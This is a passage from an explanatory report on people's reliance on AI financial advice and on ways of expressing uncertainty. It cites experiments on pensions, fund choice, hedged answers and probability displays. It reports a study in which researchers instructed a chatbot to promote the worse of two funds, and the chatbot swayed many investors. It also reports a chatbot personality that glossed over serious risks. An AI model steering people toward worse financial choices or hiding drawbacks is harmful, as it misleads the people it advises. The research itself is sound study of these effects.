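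The café buyer could make either mistake. It would be a commission error if the chatbot said the lease runs for five years and the buyer paid despite having a copy of the lease that shows two. It would be an omission error if the chatbot never mentioned the lease and the buyer never asked. Omissions may be the bigger danger in finance, because a user can look up a rule that the chatbot states but has no reason to look up a deadline that it leaves out. In Saturn's test, far more answers failed because they were incomplete than because they contained an invented rule.

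Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the evidence on automation bias and on complacency, or failing to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and people tend to check a system less after it has performed reliably for a long time. A house buyer dealing with a lender, a solicitor and an impatient seller is in a similar position to a busy pilot. The café buyer may have more time, so the cockpit results probably apply less well to them.

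### Why people sometimes avoid algorithms

Other research found people relying on algorithms too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

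Whether people follow an algorithm's advice depends partly on whether they have seen it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in 2019 that people also trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective.

A first-time user asking about the café is probably closer to algorithm appreciation than to aversion, because they haven't seen the chatbot misjudge a café, won't learn the outcome for five years, and will make the final decision themselves. If they caught it making a mistake about tax, they might move towards aversion, although that mistake would be little evidence of how good its café forecast is.

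### Measuring how far someone moves

Researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose the buyer thinks the café has an 80% chance of success, the chatbot says 60%, and the buyer settles on 70%. The buyer has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it completely. The client with £60,000 has a break-even probability of 72%, so moving from 80% to 70% changes their decision from buying to refusing. If they had started at 90%, the same weight would leave them at 75%, and they would still buy.

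The best weight depends on who is better informed. If the client's errors and the chatbot's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the typical size of the client's error and $\sigma_a$ is the typical size of the adviser's. If the client is typically 20 points out and the chatbot 10, the client should give the advice a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5.

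Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in 2026 that people gave an algorithm's prediction only slightly more weight when it was more informative relative to their own. An average weight of 0.5 can therefore include people who trust a good adviser too little and others who trust a bad one too much.

### Two portfolios for the same pension

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI advice changes pension choices. The participants were 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. In spring 2024, they divided a hypothetical balance among 11 products, then saw a portfolio that an AI had recommended and could revise their own.

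Half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 60% in high-risk products, and the other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 20%. Both models used the same table of past returns and risks, and participants did not know which model their advice came from.

People's final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the two portfolios. The aggressive group ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products, out of a possible 40. On a £100,000 pension, that would be £13,700 more in risky products because of which portfolio the person saw. The models' recommendations also varied by chance. When the researchers gave each model the same request 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo produced its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times.

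Most people followed the advice partway. In total, 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among people who revised and 0.41 among all participants. (The 37% is a different measure, because it compares the two groups with each other, while the weight compares each person with their own starting point.)

The advice changed how much risk people took. The aggressive group's expected return was 1.2 percentage points higher than the cautious group's, and its volatility was 2.1 points higher. Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in return for the risk taken, as measured by the Sharpe ratio (expected return above a safe rate, divided by volatility). Taking more risk might have suited some participants and not others, but everyone in a group saw the same portfolio, regardless of age or wealth.

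Some people resisted the advice because they overrated their own choices. 27% of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. People who were wrong about this moved their portfolio 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Since the researchers asked only after the task, some participants may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

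### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The pension task had no correct answer, so it couldn't show whether people follow advice that they should reject. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a task that could. Investors in their online experiment, which they ran from the University of Bayreuth, first chose how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index:

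- **Provider A** charged 2 units on each contribution and 9% of the final value.
- **Provider B** charged 6 units on each contribution and 3% of the final value.

The better provider depends on the size of the contribution. For someone investing 50 units at a time, A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91, or 43.7 units, before any growth, and B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97, or 42.7. For someone investing 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. Both funds grow at the same rate, so neither the market's performance nor the investor's attitude to risk changes which provider is better.

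Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Others could discuss the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had randomly instructed to promote one provider. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it chose the better fund 99% of the time.

| Adviser | Correct choices when promoting the better fund | Correct choices when promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
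| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
| Paid human adviser, not a professional | 80% | 49% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot raised the share of investors who chose correctly by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and cut it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, had less influence in both directions. The professional advisers' influence was closer to the chatbot's, but only 200 investors spoke to one. The evidence that the chatbot was more influential than the professionals was statistically weak for the better fund, and no difference was detected for the worse one.

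Bad advice swayed many people even on a choice that most got right without help. Among people who invested at least 67 units at a time, for whom B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted A. Some of the 88% may have used a simple rule that happened to give the right answer, such as choosing the lower management fee. They may find it hard to defend their choice against a fluent argument.

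Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. A more specific disclosure, such as "your bank earns more if you choose Provider A", might have worked better. But in another 2026 study, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence. These results support the SEC's abandoned 2023 proposal, which didn't accept disclosure as a remedy for such conflicts.

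It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers. Investors sent both kinds of adviser about the same number of messages, most often just one, and both gave clear recommendations at similar rates. When GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness without being told who the adviser was, the chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. Those ratings accounted for much of the difference in influence. A model might rate text like its own more highly, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings. Investors may also have trusted the chatbot more because it was an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Merkle, people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

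### Judging an adviser by its manner

Takayanagi and colleagues found little sign that clients can tell good advice from bad, an ability that would let them correct for some of this themselves. Sixty people with an interest in investing played investors with particular needs, discussed four shares with a chatbot, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to buy them. The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

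The average correlation was 0.11 with a chatbot that had no information about the investor and 0.31 with one that used the investor's preferences. With the second chatbot, it was 0.48 when the chatbot had identified most of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had not, so advice based on the wrong preferences tended to lead investors towards the wrong shares. Yet participants rated the two chatbots almost the same. Both scored 5.7 out of 7 for competence, for example, and only their scores for providing information clearly differed.

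In another comparison, the chatbot had either an extroverted or a conscientious personality. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted one, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9, but their share rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it (0.12 compared with 0.26). The preference is the more secure finding, because Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in rankings.

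The extroverted chatbot used more positive words and often passed over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain language. A company that chose between them by user ratings alone would probably pick the one that said less about risks. Satisfaction was only slightly more informative in the Bayreuth experiment, where investors rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.1 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.8 when it promoted the worse one.

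Professional language also makes advice more appealing. For *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice on eight financial decisions in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. When 285 US adults ranked the three versions of one piece of advice, 47% put the planner's style first, 29% the community's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style was just as popular when the advice wasn't labelled with its source.

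A chatbot can easily write like a financial planner, so a professional style is poor evidence that a qualified person has checked the advice. The study measured what people preferred and what they said they would follow, so it doesn't show how many would have acted on the advice. Participants worried more about harm from advice on high-stakes decisions, which suggests that people pay some attention to the stakes.

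### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation could help a client check advice or just make the advice more convincing. In the Korean experiment, half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The true effect could be anything from a small decrease to an increase of about 22 percentage points, so explanations may still influence how far people follow advice.

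*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on questions with known answers. The 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

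People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy didn't detectably change. Further analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't raise reliance further, but they made people slower to decide.

People can rely on an AI more without becoming more accurate. In a made-up example, an AI is right about 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people follow it on 85% of the questions it gets right and 65% of those it gets wrong, so they follow it 79 times and get 70 answers right. If explanations raise those rates to 88% and 75%, people follow it 84 times but get only 69 answers right, because they accept more of its mistakes.

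An explanation is more useful if the client can check it. A café buyer can check "this assumes that the lease runs until 2031" by reading the lease, but can verify little in "the café should do well because demand is strong". None of these experiments tested that difference directly. Separate experiments have tested whether stating a probability or a doubt helps people reject bad advice.

### Small stakes, short tasks and older models

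Participants in all these experiments had far less at risk than people deciding about a pension or a café share. The Korean participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, or about £17, depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. In the Bayreuth experiment, choosing the worse fund cost investors less than 10p on average, so they had little reason to question the chatbot closely. People with £50,000 at risk might check advice more carefully, but they might also be anxious and rely more on an adviser who sounds sure. Experiments with small payments can't show which effect is stronger.

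The tasks were also short. The Bayreuth experiment took about 14 minutes, which left participants little time to think the choice over or ask a friend. In Yonder's survey, most people who used AI for financial products said they compared its answer with other sources. If they do, the experiments may overstate how often bad advice leads to a bad decision. On the other hand, people may trust a chatbot they have used for months to a degree that no short experiment can reproduce.

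The models were older or smaller than the best ones available now. The Korean advice came from 2024 models, and Takayanagi and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B, which the best current systems far outperform. Better models should give better advice, but people may also check it less. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its users, who used to catch 60% of the errors, no longer catch any. The share of answers that mislead someone would rise from 4% to 5%.

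Some studies have followed real investors, mostly users of specialised services. Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that a robo-adviser improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, especially for people whose portfolios had been poorly diversified. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that robo-advice in employee savings plans made people pay more attention to their investments and trade more. Yang and colleagues (2026) found in a field experiment with savings bank customers that adding a human adviser could make people more willing to follow an AI's advice.

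None of these three studies measured what people lose by following a general-purpose chatbot. The Pearl.com survey covered such losses, but it relied on people's own accounts and couldn't show what they would have done otherwise. In a better study, researchers might randomly offer some savers access to a chatbot, then compare their bank and investment records with those of savers who weren't offered it. The records could show a missed deadline or an unnecessary fee within months, but a loss like the café buyer's might take five years to appear.

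## Which ways of expressing uncertainty help people decide?

Most ways of expressing doubt make people rely on an AI less, but few have helped them make better decisions. This can happen because people who become wary of an adviser may reject its good advice along with the bad. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many questions people would get right with two hypothetical kinds of warning.

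| Warning | Share of right answers followed | Share of wrong answers followed | Questions people get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 66 |
| The same warning on every answer | 70% | 70% | 58 |
| A warning only on doubtful answers | 90% | 60% | 75 |

The warning on every answer reduces reliance the most, from 90 answers followed to 70, but people do worse with it than with no warning. The selective warning works because it changes which answers people follow. An adviser can give selective warnings only if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, and current models' confidence does so only partly.

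### Disclaimers

US fund advertisements that quote past returns must warn that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha found in 2010 that this warning changed neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. A stronger warning, which told people that funds with high returns generally don't keep beating their rivals, lowered both. It gave people a fact they could use to correct their forecasts, rather than just a reminder that forecasts can be wrong.

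Some readers find a disclaimer reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. In written comments, some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said the information was more convincing because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

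The comments show that people can read a disclaimer this way, but not how many do. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it influenced them. That measure is doubtful, because even when there was no disclaimer, participants rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 when it was in bold.

More detailed warnings reduce trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment with 500 US adults on using AI for health information. One group saw only a standard warning that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each of which described a risk, showed an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. Average trust was 2.7 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.1 among those who didn't. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about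 AI risks in general.

But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.9 out of 5 with the cards and 4.0 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding an explanation of how language models work and why that leads to errors made no detectable difference to confidence either. In further analysis, people who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than without them, while people who dislike effortful thinking were less confident with them.

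Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results can't show whether anyone made a better decision. Lower trust could help a café buyer who was about to pay without seeing the lease, but it could also lead a saver to ignore a correct warning that a pension transfer offer is about to expire.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge applies to one statement, so it can show people which answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, took many of their measures from an experiment on hedges that other researchers ran in September 2023. In that experiment, 404 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most of them also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. For some participants, the researchers began some of the answers with a personal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems",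 or an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, some with an impersonal hedge | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, some with a personal hedge | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

The personal hedge significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved people's accuracy. The impersonal hedge also reduced agreement and improved accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. In the group that saw personal hedges, people answered 52% of questions correctly when the AI gave a hedged wrong answer and 44% when it gave an unhedged wrong one. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points. These hedges didn't track the AI's accuracy well, so better-placed ones might have helped more.

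People without the AI still did at least as well as any other group, probably because 93% of them said they had searched the internet themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. The personal hedge led people to do more of their own searching, which they reported for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. It also made them less willing to use the system in future, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave the hedge out.

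Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people would rely on an answer, depending on its opening phrase:

| Opening phrase | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
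| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the smaller differences between phrases mean little. The lowest-rated phrases also include "maybe", which may explain part of their effect. Still, none of these phrases suits an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Almost everyone would reject the answer after "I'm not sure, maybe", and most people would accept it after "most likely".

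People also have trouble telling from ordinary chatbot answers how sure the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who saw ordinary explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

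Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An adviser therefore has a reason to keep its explanations short unless the client can check them.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, people judged the AI's accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39%.

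This is probably because these people had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. They lacked specialist knowledge, whereas the participants in the 2023 experiment could search the internet. A hedge is more useful if it comes with a way to check. For example, an adviser that isn't sure the deposit limit is £85,000 could direct the saver to the compensation scheme's website, since they might otherwise have to guess.

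### Words or numbers?

People disagree widely about what words for probability mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, thought the chance was about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Likely" has the same problem even when an organisation defines it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's vocabulary in 24 countries in 2014 and found that people read its terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning.

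This ambiguity could change the café decision. The client with £60,000 needs at least a 72% chance of success to justify buying. Under the IPCC's definition, "likely" could mean 68%, at which they should refuse, or 80%, at which they should buy. If the adviser says "about 60%", the client can see that the estimate is below the threshold. A range of "between 50% and 70%" would lead to the same choice, so the number doesn't have to be precise.

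Advisers may worry that clients will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles and colleagues, reports five studies of this question, using facts such as the unemployment rate. When people saw a numerical range, they noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure only slightly less or no less. Trust fell more when the text said in words that the figure was uncertain. People didn't register any uncertainty from words such as "about" and "estimated".

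Ranges don't reassure everyone. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. Most investment questions also require forecasts, so the mild results for established facts may not fully apply to them.

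An adviser can also sound confident while giving an uncertain forecast. In 11 studies published in 2018, Gaertig and Simmons found that people rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability. Clients may therefore think better of an adviser who says "I estimate a 60% chance that the café succeeds" than of one who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will succeed". The first statement also gives them more information. However, the studies measured what people thought of the advice, not whether they used the probabilities well.

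### Ranges, frequencies and charts

An AI adviser can also express a probability as a frequency, such as "60 out of 100 cafés like this succeed". Researchers have long recommended frequencies because many people struggle with percentages. But *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) notes that the evidence for this advice is inconclusive when an AI reports its confidence.

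Frequencies help more when someone has to combine several probabilities. Suppose an audit is right 80% of the time and 60% of cafés succeed. It isn't obvious from those percentages how likely a café is to succeed if it passes the audit. Frequencies make this easier to work out. Out of 100 cafés, 56 pass and 48 of those succeed, so the chance is about 86%. In a 2017 meta-analysis of problems like this, McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of people got the right answer with frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. Most people still got it wrong with frequencies, so the adviser should also do the calculation for the client.

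A range is a poor way to describe the café share, because the share will be worth either £110,000 or nothing. A quantile dot plot can show this by drawing a fixed number of equally likely outcomes as dots. With 20 dots, 12 would be stacked at £110,000 and 8 at zero, so the buyer could see the gap between the two outcomes and count how many dots represent failure.

Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested how dot plots affect people's decisions. Participants chose when to leave for a bus, earning more for using their time well and less if they missed the bus. People who saw no information about uncertainty earned an average of 92% of what the best possible choices would have paid. Those who saw plots with 50 dots earned 97% and chose more consistently. Written probabilities did less well, and their results depended on which probability the display gave.

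This is some of the best evidence that a format can improve decisions, because participants faced an uncertain future and two possible mistakes, one worse than the other. But they made the same kind of choice many times for small rewards, whereas a café buyer can't practise the decision first.

Simulation partly substitutes for practice. In 2013, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley had people draw possible returns from a portfolio one at a time before deciding how much to invest. Compared with people who read a description, they took more risk, were less likely to overestimate the chance of a loss, and were no less satisfied with their returns afterwards. More accurate beliefs are a benefit, but more risk suits only some clients. For the café, a simulation would show the client losing £50,000 in about four draws out of ten.

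Simpler displays can leave out important information. Markus and colleagues had 104 people answer customer emails with help from an AI that ranked eight possible replies. Half saw a score for each reply, such as 0.57, and the others saw a traffic light. On two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

In one of these emails, the top two scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the traffic lights showed yellow and red. With scores, 96% of people chose correctly, compared with 84% with traffic lights. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. There, 66% chose correctly with scores and 88% with traffic lights. The colours hurt when they made the right answer look bad, but helped when they made people treat two close options as equal. Only two emails tested this, and they may have differed in other ways. But an amber light for the café would have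 a similar fault, because it would hide that a 60% chance is enough for some clients and too low for others.

Even experts can overestimate what a chart conveys. The Bank of England's fan charts show forecasts for variables such as inflation as coloured bands that widen over time. In April 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to drop the charts, which he thought had weak foundations and gave the public little information. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios instead, to show how the forecast would change if, for example, energy prices rose. His advice was an expert judgement about a central bank rather than the result of an experiment on readers.

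A scenario shows what the outcome depends on. For the café, an adviser could say that the chance of success is 90% with a long lease and 30% with a short one, so the client knows to check the length of the lease. But a scenario without a probability may seem more likely than it is because it makes a good story, so the adviser should also say how likely each lease is.

### Does it help to say where the uncertainty comes from?

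Outcome uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty call for different responses, so labelling them might help people decide how far to rely on an AI. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested this in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 US participants. People estimated a price from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical local income. They then saw the AI's price range and could revise their estimate. The researchers used the weight of advice to measure how far each person moved towards the middle of the range.

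In the first experiment, each person judged 12 houses, with ranges that varied from 3% to 90% on either side of the AI's estimate. Half the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty", meaning natural variation in prices or missing details about the house. The others learned that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", meaning the AI had seen too few similar houses. Everyone first took a tutorial and passed a test on the meaning of their label.

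People relied less on the AI's ranges when they were wider. Among people who saw the "data uncertainty" label and whose own estimate lay outside the AI's range, the fitted results imply that they gave the narrowest ranges a weight of about 0.87 and the widest about 0.57.

The label made no significant difference. As ranges widened, reliance seemed to fall faster when people thought the AI lacked knowledge, but chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 8% of the time. Holstein and colleagues present this as a finding in their conclusion, which is a stronger claim than their result supports.

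Prior beliefs had a much larger effect. People moved far less toward the AI's estimate if their own first estimate already fell inside its range. When the range extended 30% either side of the AI's estimate, the fitted weight people gave that estimate was about 0.31 if their own was inside the range and 0.77 if it was outside. For those inside, the width of the range hardly mattered.

Some of this is reasonable, since someone whose estimate is within the range has less reason to change it. But a wider range is more likely to include whatever the person already believed, so an unsure adviser can seem to confirm a client's guess. Suppose the buyer expects the café to make £38,000 next year, and the chatbot's 90% prediction interval is £5,000 to £40,000. The buyer's figure is inside the interval but close to the top. The chatbot could prevent a false sense of agreement by adding its central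 estimate and the chance that profit will reach £38,000.

In the second experiment, each person estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall range. The others also saw a rating for each source of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was about the same in both groups, with a weight of 0.48 for the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings.

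The ratings did seem to affect when people ignored the AI altogether. People who saw the ratings rejected its advice more often when either source of uncertainty was high. The evidence for this was reasonably clear for outcome uncertainty and slightly weaker for knowledge uncertainty, but it came from an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory. The average weight these people gave the AI's advice was 0.88 when both uncertainties were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, at least half of the responses didn't move towards the AI's estimate.

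People reacted to the two sources in much the same way. For both, reliance fell with each step in the rating from "very low" to "very high", and no difference between the sources was statistically significant. Participants seem to have treated both ratings as measures of how bad the advice was.

Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether people's price estimates became more accurate. In the first experiment, the researchers centered the wider ranges further from the true price, so it made sense to rely on them less. But that doesn't show that people adjusted their estimates by the right amount.

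The experiments also didn't test the main reason to separate the two sources, which is that people can sometimes reduce one of them by getting more information. Participants couldn't ask for more information about a house or have the AI study more sales, so they couldn't act on the label. A café buyer who learns that the uncertainty comes from an unread lease can ask to see it. An adviser should probably name the missing fact rather than rely on the label "knowledge uncertainty", which the experiments used a tutorial and a test to explain.

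### Marking doubtful words and steps

One answer can contain claims that the model is sure of and others that it isn't. In their own experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing this in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them right and half wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web. Everyone saw the same answers, but uncertainty appeared in one of four ways, with 48 people in each group:

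- **None:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar with one uncertainty score.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with a score.
- **Words:** red highlighting, darker where the model was less sure of a word.

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement was higher both when the AI was right (89% compared with 83%) and when it was wrong (57% compared with 52%), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

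Scoring each step instead made people check less, while their agreement with the AI hardly changed. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere. But the scores came from the model, which may be too confident in a wrong answer, so people who rely on them instead of checking could miss errors.

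None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The share of correct answers was 66% with no uncertainty information, 65% with either highlighted words or scored steps, and 62% with one overall score, and chance could explain these differences. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the models' overconfidence and the difficulty of the questions as possible reasons.

The results don't show that the level of detail alone caused these effects, because each display also used a different picture, and the word scores came from token probabilities while the others came from asking the model. Token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, so a dark red word doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact.

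A plain sentence such as "I haven't seen the lease, and the answer depends on it" could help the café's buyer more than a detailed diagram, because it makes clear what nobody has checked. A diagram with separate scores for the café's location, prices and competitors might make the buyer feel that somebody had examined the business thoroughly.

### Making people think first

One alternative to describing uncertainty is to make people think before they accept a system's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion in one version, wait for it in another, and click to see it in a third.

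These methods, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them perform better. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited most. Zhou and colleagues found a similar divide with their risk cards, which were associated with lower confidence among people who dislike such thinking. Both methods may therefore be least helpful to the clients who are most likely to accept a fluent answer.

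An AI's advice can still influence people who have already made their own choice. The Korean employees in the experiment by Choi and colleagues chose a pension portfolio before seeing the AI's version, and most of them then moved towards it. Every participant chose first, so the experiment can't show whether the advice would have had more influence if they had seen it before choosing.

Go et al. built an interface for an AI financial adviser that used nudges, meaning design features that steer people towards a choice, and sometimes added deliberate scepticism. The nudges made people more inclined to invest, but less so when the scepticism appeared beside them. People who intend to invest may not go on to do so. Decision quality depended on how the nudges and scepticism were combined, so a firm can't assume that adding a sceptical message will improve its customers' choices. If a nudge pushes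 people towards an unsuitable product, removing it would be more direct than adding a second message to counteract it.

### Which findings come from financial tasks?

Much of the evidence comes from outside finance, and many of the studies measured trust or reliance without measuring decisions.

| Way of expressing uncertainty | Trust or reliance | Decision quality | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disclaimer | Little or no effect | Didn't correct expected returns | Fund advertisements |
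| Detailed risk messages | Lower trust | Not measured | Health information |
| "I'm not sure, but" | Lower agreement | Better, with web search available | Medical questions |
| Phrases matched to the model's confidence | Closer to the model's real accuracy | No improvement | Multiple-choice questions |
| Wider ranges | Lower reliance | Not measured | House prices |
| Dot plots | Not measured | Better | Catching a bus |
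| Simulated returns | More investment risk taken | More accurate beliefs about losses | Portfolio choice |
| Highlighted words | Higher agreement | No detectable change | Medical questions |
| Scored reasoning steps | Less outside checking | No detectable change | Medical questions |
| Thinking first | Less overreliance | Better when the AI was wrong | Choosing ingredients |
| Built-in scepticism | Weaker effect of nudges | Depended on the combination | AI investment adviser |

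The house-price experiments are closer to finance than the medical ones, but participants only estimated prices and could earn a $1.30 bonus for good estimates. In Todkar's survey, about 30% of the ratings concerned financial passages, and people rated the information without having to act on it.

The medical results probably carry over best to questions of fact. A person can look up a tax rate or a deposit limit, so a hedge that prompts them to search should help. The bus experiment is a closer match for questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether the café will succeed, because people had to weigh an uncertain future against the consequences of each mistake. Its results support showing the client the possible outcomes in a form they can count.

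Some of these methods may also work less well in finance, where the adviser's owner can profit from persuading people, an incentive missing from most of the tests. When Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot to promote the worse of two funds, disclosing the bank's interest didn't detectably reduce the chatbot's influence. They didn't test whether a hedge or a stated probability would have worked better. Their task would suit such a test because one fund is clearly better for each investor, so researchers could see whether the added doubt protected people from the bad recommendation without putting them off the good one.

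## What should an AI adviser do differently as the stakes rise?

As the stakes rise, an AI adviser should find out more before it recommends anything and make its recommendation conditional on the facts it still lacks, rather than just add more warnings. A direct answer is enough for a small purchase that the client can undo, because a mistake costs little and the client's finances hardly affect the choice.

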